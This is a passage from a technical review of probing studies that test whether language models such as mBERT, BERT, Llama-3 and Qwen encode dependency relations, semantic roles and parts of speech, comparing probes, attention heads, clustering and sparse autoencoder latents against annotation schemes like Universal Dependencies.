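The patterns for adjectives and adjuncts may have the same cause. If activations include a component for a word's place in the sentence, subtracting the dependent's activation from the head's gives that component opposite signs for the two word orders. The two orders would then separate on the map whatever the relation was. Another of the paper's experiments also suggests that the adjective split is shallow. Probes trained on languages where adjectives nearly always precede the noun recovered 84% of French adjective links with that order and 86% with the reverse order, so whatever they use to link an adjective to its noun works in both positions.

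The group of sentence-initial articles has an even simpler explanation. This version of mBERT distinguishes capital letters, so "The" and "the" are different tokens.

The four kinds of determiner are familiar from grammar books. UD distinguishes them too, but in the properties it lists for each word (such as "definite article") rather than in the relation's name. A researcher who compared the map only with the relation labels would miss that UD makes these distinctions.

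Relative pronouns and subordinators are harder to sort. UD labels "who" in "the man who is hungry" as a subject, and "that" in "I know that she saw me" as a marker. Both introduce a subordinate clause, and some grammars of English put the "that" of "the book that I read" in the same class as the "that" of "I know that". But the shared group was separate from most other markers, so it does not match the whole class of subordinators. It might instead reflect the words' position at the start of a clause.

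### Negation

Negation is the clearest example on the map of a known category without its own label. UD version 2 treats "not" as an adverbial modifier, like "quickly", but on the map "not" and its Farsi and Chinese equivalents form a group of their own. As Chi and colleagues point out in a footnote, UD version 1 had a separate relation called neg, and so did the older Stanford Dependencies scheme. Version 2 reorganised the annotation by removing neg and recording negation as a property of the word instead. Someone who knew only the current list of relations might therefore report the group as a distinction that linguists had missed.

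The group matches something linguists had already named, but it is less clear that it represents a relation. It contains a few words that mean the same thing in different languages, so it could be a group for the meaning "not". The English words "never" and "hardly" could help to decide, because they share some of the grammar of "not". People say "she hardly slept, did she?" with the same positive tag as "she didn't sleep, did she?". A group that included these words would be better evidence for a grammatical class than one that contained only translations of "not".

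### How far to trust the map

t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are, and the distances between groups on its maps often mean little. Chi and colleagues redrew a map of English and French links with four settings of the method's main parameter, and the patches appeared each time. When they used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the two directions with the most variation, they saw no clear pattern. This is weaker evidence against the groups than it may seem. If relations have perpendicular directions, a flat projection has room for only two of them.

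A bigger weakness is that the researchers judged the groups by eye and gave no precision or recall for any of them. By contrast, latent subclass learning, a method from the same year, has a probe form its own classes, which researchers can then score.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues later studied a similar question quantitatively, in English only, in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). They tested BERT-large and two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that two links with the same UD label are more similar in direction than two links with different labels. Guessing gives 50%.

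| Vectors compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| Raw activations, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe, trained with relation labels | 95% |
| Polar probe on a random network | 50% |

The structural probe made the relations slightly harder to tell apart, perhaps partly because of its training objective. "The dog was chased by the cat" has two determiner links, and a perfect structural probe would make them perpendicular although they have the same label. The AUC also falls when links with the same label form several tight groups, the kind of structure that Chi and colleagues reported. If adjectives form two such groups, many pairs of adjective links will point in different directions even though the groups are real. The 74% is therefore evidence against one shared direction per UD label, but not against smaller groups within the labels.

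Diego-Simón and colleagues think the 80% for raw activations arises because words with the same part of speech have similar activations. Subtracting a determiner's activation from a noun's gives a different result from subtracting a noun's from a verb's, even if the model represents no relations. Subjects and objects are a better test, since both usually link a noun to a verb. Chi and colleagues found that these two overlapped when they reduced the activations with PCA before drawing the map, and separated when they used the structural probe, which counts in favour of their method. Still, subjects usually precede the verb and objects follow it in most of the 11 languages, so position could also explain this separation.

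The polar probe's 95% result shows that one linear transformation can give each UD relation its own direction. The probe learned those directions from UD's labels, though, so it can't show which relations a model would distinguish without those labels.

### Relations in attention heads

Limisiewicz and colleagues examined BERT's attention heads instead of training a probe. These heads are unrelated to the head of a dependency. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads working in parallel. For each word, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the words in the sentence, and words with more weight contribute more information.

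To measure how well an attention head follows a relation, they computed

DepAcc = |{(i, j) ∈ E : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E|

E is the set of links with a given label, each written as a pair from word i to word j, and A[i] is the row of weights for word i. The formula gives the share of these links for which word i's largest weight falls on word j. For determiners, for example, "the" counts as correct in "the dog" if its largest weight falls on "dog". The researchers calculated this share both from dependent to head and from head to dependent. They also averaged the weights of up to four attention heads when that improved the score.

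In English BERT, the averaged attention heads linked determiners to their nouns 97.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a baseline that always guesses the most common relative position. They linked objects to their verbs 89.3% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the baseline. Adverbial clauses ("because I forgot them") were much harder, at 40.7% against a baseline of 9.3%.

Individual attention heads often didn't correspond to a single UD relation. One head in layer 3 linked adjectives to their nouns when the two were at most two positions apart, and one in layer 7 did so at longer distances. Together they split the adjective relation by distance, which no grammar does. Other heads linked adjectives, determiners and auxiliaries to the words they depend on. This merges three UD relations, but it resembles an old idea in linguistics, that a phrase has a central word on which the others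 depend.

### When the annotation scheme changes

After looking at the attention weights, Limisiewicz and colleagues made three changes to UD so that it would fit BERT better:

- In "cat is an animal", UD makes "animal" the root and attaches "is" to it. They made "is" the root.
- In "there is a spoon", UD does not count "there" as a subject. They did.
- In "apples, oranges and pears", UD attaches both later nouns to "apples". They attached each noun to the one before it.

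With these changes, accuracy from verbs to their subjects rose from 70.1% to 76.0% in English BERT, not mBERT. The paper's appendix weakens this as evidence that the new analysis is closer to the model's own. The score for guessing the most common position also rose, from 24.6% to 45.8%, so the attention heads' advantage over guessing shrank from 45.5 points to 30.2. Much of this is probably due to the first change, which attaches a subject such as "cat" to "is", usually the next word, instead of to a noun further along. Accuracy for objects fell slightly, and the average for clausal relations fell from 41.0% to 38.3%.

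The changes also depart less from linguistics than from UD. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that their treatment of copulas (linking verbs such as "is") and coordination resembles Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a rival scheme introduced in 2018 that makes function words such as auxiliaries and prepositions the heads of their phrases. There are also good arguments for the remaining change, which attaches expletives like subjects. In English, "there" behaves like a subject in questions ("is there a spoon?") and tags ("there's a spoon, isn't there?"). A model that departs from UD in these three places could still agree with many linguists. The two 2020 studies differ on expletives, which attach like subjects in Limisiewicz and colleagues' analysis but form a separate group on the mBERT map. The results are compatible if expletives are a special kind of subject.

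Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained the structural probe on UD and SUD trees in 13 languages. For mBERT, the probe recovered UD trees better than SUD trees by 3 percentage points in layer 7, and by 4 when it could combine all layers. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish went against this trend in some layers.

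UD's advantage may come from the probe more than from mBERT. SUD trees have more levels because function words stand between the content words. The longest path from the root averages 5.91 links in SUD and 4.20 in UD. Languages with a larger difference in tree height also tended to show a larger advantage for UD (correlation 0.82). Kulmizev and colleagues also trained a full parser on top of mBERT, with training that could adjust mBERT itself. The parser did almost equally well on the two schemes (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD). If mBERT's activations really fit UD better, one might expect some of that advantage to remain.

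The choice of scheme can also affect where in a model a category appears to be. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes for labeling semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, on the same English sentences. PropBank has numbered roles that are close to syntax, VerbNet has about 30 general roles such as Agent, and FrameNet has roles for particular situations, such as Buyer and Seller. Probes on mBERT predicted all three with accuracies from 92% to 96%, but drew on different layers. For the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the layers also useful for dependency relations, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, where information about the word itself is easiest to find.

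German PropBank behaved like FrameNet rather than English PropBank. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to its creators having converted it from annotations made for FrameNet. A claim that mBERT represents semantic roles in a certain layer is therefore incomplete without the name of the annotation scheme and, sometimes, a description of how people produced the annotations.

### What later models add

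Later work has mostly asked what the structural probe responds to. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested it on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B using constructed sentences. Putting a few adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. It also did worse on links deep in a tree, which fits the suspicion that SUD's taller trees put that scheme at a disadvantage. The predictability of the words made little difference. The probe still did far better than a baseline based on distance alone, so it does pick up syntax, but with a strong bias towards nearby words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that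 this bias comes partly from the probe's training data, where most links join neighbouring words.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured the probe's accuracy separately for 42 relations in five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. In BERT, three numbers for each relation explained 74% of the variation in accuracy, and the pattern was similar in the other models. Two describe the distance between the linked words (its average and its spread). The third is the diversity of the words that serve as heads, defined as

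H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

where p(x) is how often word x is the head and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with nothing in common, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H drops to about 0.15. Each extra bit went with an accuracy about 8 points lower, after allowing for distance.

A fully abstract relation would be equally easy to find whatever words it joined, so Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a measure of how far models fall short of abstraction. The limit could also lie in the probe, which has to fit all head words with one linear transformation. Vigneaux and colleagues add that nobody has proved that the models use the structure the probe detects. Chi and colleagues had said the same of their map six years earlier, and neither group changed any activations to test this. Kuznetsov and Gurevych cite an earlier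 experiment in which disabling two BERT attention heads linked to FrameNet relations didn't reduce performance on a set of language tasks, though other heads may have served the same function.

Vigneaux and colleagues used the older Stanford labels, so their list still includes neg, the negation relation. When they grouped relations by how accuracy changes with distance, neg fell into the same cluster as cc, the relation between a conjunction such as "and" and the word it attaches to. Negation and conjunctions have little in common grammatically, but in both relations the dependent is one of a few very frequent words, and the head can be almost any part of speech.

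## Categories found by a probe that is given no labels

Unlike the polar probe, the probe in latent subclass learning is trained without the names of the relations. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained it to answer a yes/no question, such as whether two words are linked in the dependency tree. While learning to do this, the probe also sorted the "yes" cases into classes that were not defined in advance.

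### How the probe forms classes

For dependencies, the "yes" cases are linked pairs of words from an English UD treebank, and the "no" cases are random pairs with no link. An ordinary yes/no probe would compute one score from x, a summary of the pair's activations. This probe computes 32 scores, one for each hidden class, and combines them into one answer:

P(yes | x) = S / (1 + S), where S = exp(w₁·x) + … + exp(w₃₂·x)

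Each w is a learned direction. Suppose there are only three classes and a pair scores 2, 0 and −1. Then S = 7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76, and the probability of "yes" is 0.90. The first class contributes 84% of S, so the pair goes into that class. The probability of "yes" would be the same if another class had contributed the 84%, so the yes/no answers don't determine how the probe divides the "yes" cases into classes.

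It could also leave them all in one class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two terms based on entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the shares in p are even and zero when one share is 100%:

loss = yes/no error + α [log 32 − H(average p)] + β [average H(p)]

Here p is the list of a pair's 32 class shares, and α and β were both 1.5 in the main experiments. The α term favours using all the classes about equally often, and the β term favours putting each pair clearly in one class. The table shows results for the probe trained on dependencies, with and without these terms, using BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT. The effective number of classes is e to the power of the entropy of the class sizes, so four equal classes count as 4, but one huge class and three tiny ones count as little more than 1.

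| Terms used | Effective number of classes | Classes the probe hesitates between, per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| α only | 29.8 | 12.3 |
| β only | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 15.0 | 1.4 |

Labels did influence the method slightly, because Michael and colleagues chose α and β after preliminary runs that they scored against the annotators' labels for dependencies and named entities. The influence was small because a probe can get little information about 37 relations from two numbers.

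### Scoring classes that have no names

Ordinary accuracy doesn't work here, because nothing says that class 7 is supposed to be "subject". Michael and colleagues used B-cubed scores, which look at each item's companions instead. Suppose a probe sorts eight links like this:

| Class | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 2 subjects |
| B | 2 subjects |
| C | 2 objects, 2 indirect objects |

A link's precision is the share of links in its class that have its label. Its recall is the share of all links with its label that are in its class. Both counts include the link itself. Each subject has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, because the probe split the subjects into two pure classes. Each object has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, because the probe merged the objects with something else. Averaged over the eight links, precision and recall are both 0.75, so their harmonic mean, F1, is also 0.75.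 These averages don't show that the probe made opposite errors on different labels, so the scores for single labels are often more informative.

Normalised mutual information measures how much the classes reveal about the labels. In the example, the labels and the classes each have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and knowing a link's class removes 1 bit of uncertainty about its label, so the score is 1/1.5, or 0.67. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses this measure and a version corrected for chance to compare clusters from models as large as Llama-3.1-70B with human categories of concepts.

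Michael and colleagues used a pointwise version that compares two labels at a time:

nPMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

P(x, y) can be read as the probability that a random link has label x and a random member of its class has label y. For objects and indirect objects this is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125, twice the 0.0625 expected by chance, so their score is log 2 / log 8, or 0.33. Subjects and objects never share a class, so they score −1. The measure detects mergers well but misses clean splits, so subjects paired with subjects score 1 even though the probe split them into two classes.

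### What emerged from ELMo and BERT

The table gives the main results. "Words only" is a baseline that uses BERT-large's fixed vector for each token, before any layer has added context.

| Task | Effective number of annotators' classes | ELMo: F1 / classes | BERT-large: F1 / classes | Words only: F1 / classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 22.9 | 0.29 / 11.1 | 0.19 / 11.2 | 0.11 / 1.3 |
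| Named entities | 9.7 | 0.50 / 5.1 | 0.50 / 7.5 | 0.26 / 4.3 |
| Phrase types | 7.2 | 0.30 / 10.2 | 0.35 / 7.8 | 0.34 / 1.5 |
| Semantic roles | 8.7 | 0.24 / 22.4 | 0.24 / 18.7 | 0.26 / 2.8 |

Agreement with UD was low. With BERT-large, the probe given no labels scored an F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on the relation labels and 0.11 for putting every link into a single class. Multilingual BERT did best on dependencies, at 0.35. F1 alone can mislead. The words-only baseline beat both models on semantic roles, but only because it grouped most of the roles together, which gives high recall. Its nPMI scores were close to zero, so its classes were almost unrelated to the labels.

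The nPMI scores for BERT-large show a pattern in the low agreement on dependencies. Subjects, objects, obliques and some complement clauses, which all attach to verbs, tended to share classes. Determiners, adjectives, possessives and prepositions formed a second group, and relative clauses and other modifiers that follow a noun formed a third. The split between the last two groups is close to the distinction many English grammars make between premodifiers and postmodifiers of a noun, which UD doesn't label. Prepositions are the exception, since they count as words before a noun only because UD attaches them to the noun that follows. The probe could have made this split from word order alone.

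Some types of named entity matched the probe's classes much better. One or more of the classes from ELMo corresponded closely to persons, with an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for BERT-large. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may do worse on persons because its tokenizer breaks rare names into pieces. BERT-large scored higher on dates, at 0.70 compared with 0.38 for ELMo. The classes from both models separated small numbers from large ones. Laws, languages and events scored 0.03 or less with either model.

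### Why a match counts for more than a miss

In the named-entity task, the probe was trained only to detect whether a noun phrase was a named entity, but with ELMo it also separated people from places. A supervised probe can reach a high score by adding up many faint cues that happen to predict a label. Training without that label doesn't reward combining those cues, so a class is unlikely to match "person" unless the difference between persons and other entities is already prominent in the activations. Michael and colleagues therefore describe the test as having high specificity. As with any probe, a match doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

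They also say the test has low power, which means that it can easily miss structure that is there. The supervised score of 0.84 shows that BERT-large's activations contain far more information about UD relations than the 0.19 suggests. There are several ways for the probe to miss it:

- Each pair gets only one class. If the activations separate subjects from objects and also pronouns from full nouns, the probe may use its classes for the pronouns.
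- The α term favours classes of similar size, so a rare relation such as the expletive "it" is unlikely to get its own.
- The yes/no question may be answerable without the distinction.
- Michael and colleagues gave the probe the smallest hidden layer that answered the yes/no question nearly as well as the best one. In some cases that layer was too small for even a supervised probe to predict the full set of labels well.

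A class that matches no label is even harder to interpret. The reason to trust a match is that the probe and the annotators independently arrived at the same division, but only the probe supports an unfamiliar class. Such a class might be a discovery or an artifact of the α term filling the available classes.

### Are the finer semantic roles new?

In PropBank, ARG0 is usually the doer of an action and ARG1 is usually the thing affected. With BERT-large, precision and recall were 0.52 and 0.17 for ARG0, and 0.50 and 0.09 for ARG1. Michael and colleagues conclude that the probe split these roles into finer ones, and they list the split among "novel ontological distinctions" in their abstract.

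The recall figures show that the probe scattered the members of each role over many classes. The precision figures are less impressive than they look. If the probe had assigned classes at random, a label's precision would equal its share of the data, so ARG0 and ARG1, the most common roles in PropBank, would have the highest precision by chance alone.

The number of classes is also weak evidence by itself. Michael and colleagues ran the probe on coreference, which is whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The annotation doesn't divide "yes" into subtypes, but the probe still produced 14 to 16 effective classes, not far below the 19 to 22 for semantic roles. They take this as a sign that the method can find fine structure even without fine labels, but the α term could equally explain it. The loss doesn't fix the number of classes, though, which supports their reading. For relations between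 entities, such as a company and its founder, the probe produced only about 2 to 4 effective classes where the annotators had 25. Something in the activations makes semantic roles easier to subdivide than these relations.

The finer roles may be real, but linguists have distinguished roles finer than PropBank's for decades. The table compares four ways of describing "Kim" in two sentences.

| Approach | "Kim sold the car" | "Kim feared the dark" |
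|---|---|---|
| PropBank | ARG0 | ARG0 |
| Frame semantics (FrameNet) | Seller | Experiencer |
| Proto-roles | acts on purpose, causes a change, is aware | is aware |
| Levin's verb classes, as used in VerbNet | Agent | Experiencer |

In 1991, David Dowty proposed proto-roles, which replace the list of roles with a set of properties that a participant can have to different degrees. Beth Levin's verb classes (1993) group verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, and VerbNet assigns roles to each group. A probe that put the two Kims in different classes would differ from PropBank but match all the others. Michael and colleagues cite all three traditions when they discuss the result, so "novel" can only mean that the distinction is missing from the labels they used. By the terms of this report, the distinction is at best an unlabelled known category.

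It is unclear which one it might be, because the paper shows which PropBank roles the probe split but not what the members of each subclass have in common. They could be experiencers, or just pronouns or phrases close to the verb. Scoring the same classes against FrameNet, VerbNet and proto-role annotations would help to decide. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found evidence of proto-roles in multilingual BERT, but with supervised probes. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares sentence pairs that have the same agent and patient with pairs in which the two are reversed, and this comparison would be another useful check. If a subclass follows a role rather than vocabulary, its members should change when the roles are reversed.

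More recent work on roles uses broader categories. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they could find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" With the pretrained layers frozen, F1 rose from 36% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest, compared with 24% to 26% for models with random layers. They also found neurons (individual units) that were most active for agents. Switching these off made the small models worse at the task but not the large ones, where the neurons seemed to interfere with it. Neurons selective for times mattered at every model size. This is evidence that small models learn something about agents in general, but not that they learn a finer division.

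### Clustering without a task

A yes/no task biases the probe towards one kind of category. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used no task and clustered activations directly. They ran about 210,000 tokens of English news through BERT-base. Their program starts with each token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the spread within clusters when combined, until 1,000 are left. The method resembles the one Brown and colleagues used to build word classes in 1992, but it compares activations instead of neighbouring words, so "love" can be in one cluster as a noun and another as a verb.

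Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label. Most of the labels came from automatic taggers. In BERT's last layer, 30% of clusters matched one of the detailed part-of-speech tags used for English, which distinguish singular from plural nouns, for example. When they merged these into nine broad tags, the figure rose to 50%. No more than 10% of clusters matched a tag in any one of the syntactic or semantic tag sets, and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters.

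Three annotators also looked at 279 of the clusters and judged 87% of them meaningful. They used 174 labels to describe them, of which 152 were semantic (such as places in Germany), 11 lexical, 10 morphological and only one syntactic. This doesn't show that BERT's last layer contains little syntax, because before clustering, Dalvi and colleagues had removed all closed-class words, such as determiners and prepositions, and any word that occurred more than ten times. This excluded most of the words that serve a grammatical function in English.

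*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to seven models and all their layers. Between 44% (XLNet) and 72% (XLM-R, a multilingual model) of the clusters matched some label. XLM-R's high figure is due in large part to spelling, because its tokenizer cuts words into many small pieces and the labels included shared strings of letters, which matched up to 48% of clusters. Detailed part-of-speech tags matched at most 26%, and phrase labels at most 7%. With broad tags, the overall range rose to 55–81%.

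These percentages measure precision and ignore recall. A cluster with 1% of all adjectives counts as a full match, and Sajjad and colleagues point out that one containing only "good" and "great" would also match "adjective". Making more and smaller clusters therefore raises the score, the same problem that the old scores for word classes had. The set-up can also change the result greatly. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT matched a part-of-speech tag, nearly three times the share that Dalvi and colleagues found.

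### What the unmatched clusters contained

Most of the unmatched clusters that the papers describe are combinations of familiar categories. One contained several forms of the same verbs, so no single tag for past tense or "-ing" forms covered 90% of it. Another mixed singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. A third combined places with related adjectives, and the 2024 paper reports a similar cluster with "Sweden" and "Swedish". Sajjad and colleagues checked how many detailed part-of-speech tags are needed to cover 90% of a cluster. Three or fewer were enough for 38% of the clusters in BERT and 65% in XLM-R. This test is generous because each additional tag makes a cluster easier to cover.

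Sajjad and colleagues call some clusters "novel", such as a set of verbs with similar meanings in all their forms. Grammarians would call the forms of one verb a lexeme and the whole group of verbs a semantic class. One unmatched cluster consists of verbs for mental processes. The dictionary database WordNet has a label for exactly these verbs, and Sajjad and colleagues apply it to another cluster in the same paper. These clusters go unmatched more because of the 90% rule and the list of labels than because the models contain anything unfamiliar.

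The clusters of decimal numbers come closer to a grammatical distinction. Dalvi and colleagues found one cluster for percentages ("9.6 percent") and another for amounts of money ("9.6 billion euros"), although the tagger gives both kinds of number the same tag. BERT processes the words on both sides of a number, so the two clusters may differ only because of the word that comes next.

Some clusters made no sense to the annotators. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may group words by a relation that people can't recognise. The clustering alone doesn't show whether a cluster reflects such a relation or is just a bad cluster.

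### Clustering in newer models

Hierarchical clustering compares every token with every other, so it scales badly. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried it on a Qwen model in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, where it used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. Their alternative, which learns a fixed list of typical activations and assigns each token to the nearest one, handled 500,000 tokens with 2.5 gigabytes. However, they evaluated it on news topics, film reviews and toxic comments, and removed punctuation and common function words before inspecting the results, so it has not yet provided much evidence about grammar.

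*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) is more like the earlier studies. It learns 2,000 recurring patterns per layer from Llama-3's activations on Jane Austen's *Emma* and correlates them with part-of-speech tags. Commas and adjectives had similar patterns in early layers but diverged in later ones. Grammars don't group commas with adjectives, but both often come between other words in a noun phrase, so position is a likely explanation for the similarity.

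The largest recent study of this kind is *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026). They clustered 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using a method that leaves out tokens outside dense regions. A second language model then classified each cluster from its most common tokens and a few examples. It labelled 45% of the Llama clusters and 53% of the Qwen clusters "syntactic". These figures can't be compared with the 30% for BERT. The second model's instructions defined "syntactic" to include punctuation, formatting, pieces of words and position in the sentence, so a cluster of commas would count. Also, the median share of tokens in any cluster was only 45% across the models in the study. Running a part-of-speech tagger and a UD parser over the same tokens would show how many of the "syntactic" clusters correspond to grammatical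 categories.

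## Parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder

Clustering puts each token in only one group, so "dogs" can't be in both a group of nouns and a group of plurals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have this limit, because several latents are active on each token. Bondielli and colleagues tested how the latents of one SAE relate to the 17 parts of speech in Universal Dependencies (UD).

The study used Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, and an existing SAE with 131,072 latents. The text came from GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens that includes news, blogs, academic writing and legal texts. For each word, the study recorded which latents were active at layer 30, close to the model's output, and how strongly. When the tokenizer split a word, only the first piece was kept. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at a word contain no information about the words that follow.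 At the start of "Fun evenings are rare", nothing yet shows whether "fun" is a noun or an adjective, so no probe could get every tag right from these activations.

### A group of latents for each tag

For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell its tokens from all others, and ranked the latents by how much weight the probe gave them in favour of the tag. They then measured the coverage of the top k latents:

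Cov(k) = (1/|T|) Σ 1[at least one of the top k latents is active on t]

T is the set of tokens with the tag, and the sum runs over each token t in T. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a text has ten determiners: six of "the", three of "a" and one "this". If the top latent is active on "the", the second on "a" and the third on "this", coverage rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.0 as each latent is added. Bondielli and colleagues took the smallest group that reached 0.95, which here would be all three latents.

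Multiplying out the percentages in the paper's appendix gives the size of each group.

| Type of class | Latents needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| Open | noun 34, interjection 38, verb 52, proper noun 60, adverb 72, adjective 81 |
| Closed | coordinating conjunction 4, particle 8, determiner 11, numeral 12, adposition 16, subordinating conjunction 17, pronoun 20, auxiliary 28 |
| Other | punctuation 7, symbol 26, unclassified 82 |

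After removing duplicates, 498 latents remain, and 12% of them belong to the groups of two or more tags. A classifier using only these latents reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the whole SAE. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the 498 with random latents, and to 0.24 when they replaced all of them. Random latents are a weak baseline, though. Only a small fraction of an SAE's latents are active on any one token, so a random selection will be inactive on most words.

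Every open class needs more latents than any closed class. Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in how abstractly the model represents the two kinds of class. English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, and four latents could cover them with one for "and", one for "or" and so on, without any latent for the category. In the researchers' constructed sentences where the determiner was always "the", the determiner group's activity stayed at a single level. Closed classes by definition have few members and rarely gain new ones, so the difference in latent counts may follow from vocabulary size alone.

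Nouns don't fit this explanation so well. They have by far the largest vocabulary, so they would need the most latents if each latent responded to one word. But they need only 34, fewer than half as many as adjectives. Some of these latents must therefore be active on many different nouns. These could be latents for nouns in general or latents that are active on almost anything, and coverage doesn't distinguish between the two.

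### Recall without precision

Coverage measures recall, so a latent active on every token would have perfect coverage of all 17 tags. Ranking the latents by the probe's weights gives only a little protection against this, because a probe can use a latent that is strongly active on determiners and weakly active elsewhere, whereas coverage counts any activation above zero.

Bondielli and colleagues measured precision on simple sentences they had constructed, such as "I see the dog" and "There is a dog". They gave a word a tag if at least one latent in that tag's group was active on it. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision was 0.19, so a typical word got about five tags, usually including the right one. Some of the extra tags came from latents that respond to whatever token comes first in a sentence. In "I saw the cute cat", these latents were active on "I" and looked like latents for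 pronouns. Putting "1." in front of the sentence moved their activity to the numeral.

For the treebank, they calculated a distinctiveness score for each tag:

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

M(c, c′) is the share of tokens tagged c that activate at least one latent in the group for c′, and the sum runs over all 17 tags. The mean score was 0.27. It would be 1/17, or 0.06, if every group were equally likely to be active on every token, so the groups distinguish the tags to some extent. Determiners scored 0.35 and 97.7% of them activated their own group, so the average determiner activated latents from 2.8 groups in total. Interjections scored 0.09, and the average interjection activated latents from nearly ten groups.

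By the formula, a score of 1 means that tokens of the category activate no other group. The paper interprets it as meaning that the group is active only on its own category, which is a different property. If the determiner group were also active on most pronouns, the score for pronouns would fall and the score for determiners would stay the same. The published scores therefore don't show which groups are precise.

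Precision is higher when a classifier can use the strength of each latent as well as whether it is active. The classifier with 498 latents had a precision of at least 0.82 for 13 of the 17 tags. It did worst on the miscellaneous tag X (0.14) and on symbols (0.33), which are rare in the treebank. So the 498 latents contain the information needed for tagging, but mostly in their combined strengths. An active latent from the noun group is poor evidence that a word is a noun.

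Some of the overlap between groups could reflect English grammar. The latents for subordinating conjunctions were often active on prepositions, which Bondielli and colleagues attribute partly to words such as "after" and "since" that UD puts in both classes. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) treats "after" as a preposition in both "after lunch" and "after we ate". A latent active on "after" in both uses would fit that analysis, but it might only be detecting the word. It would support the grammar's larger class only if it were also active on other words with both uses, such as "before" and "until". Latent 86665 was among the strongest for determiners, pronouns and punctuation. Grammars that class "my" with "the" could explain the overlap between determiners and pronouns, but no grammar includes punctuation marks such as commas in that class.

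### Compared with plain word embeddings

The paper's most important comparison is with probes that don't use an SAE. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings (layer 0) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
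| SAE latents, each word given a random tag | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Word embeddings contain no context, so "drink" has the same embedding in "to drink" and "the drink". A probe on these embeddings did exactly as well as the probe on the SAE, so the overall scores can be explained without assuming that the latents respond to a word's role in its sentence. A probe on the raw activations at layer 30 did better than either, which suggests that the SAE lost some grammatical information or made it harder for a linear probe to use.

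Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the last row that word identity plays only a minor role. They followed Hewitt and Liang's design, which assigns tags to words at random so that a probe can only succeed by memorising them, and accuracy fell by 34 points. This is good evidence that the probe didn't just learn a list of words and their tags. However, it could still be using information about words that is already in the latents. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so real tags are easier to learn from embeddings than random ones, even without context. The control supports the claim that the latents group words into classes, but embeddings also do this.

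Scoring the probes on words that can take more than one tag would show whether the latents add anything. If the SAE probe distinguished the noun "drink" from the verb and the embedding probe didn't, the overall tie would matter much less. Bondielli and colleagues' results for other layers don't suggest a large gain from context. At layer 2, where the model has done little processing, 530 latents were enough for an accuracy of 0.87, the same as at layer 30. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.77 to 0.81 between those layers.

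SAEs often do no better than simpler methods. Bondielli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others in which probes on SAE latents didn't consistently beat simple baselines across 113 classification tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests whether an intervention makes a model answer in a chosen language. Directions computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and those from SAE latents scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

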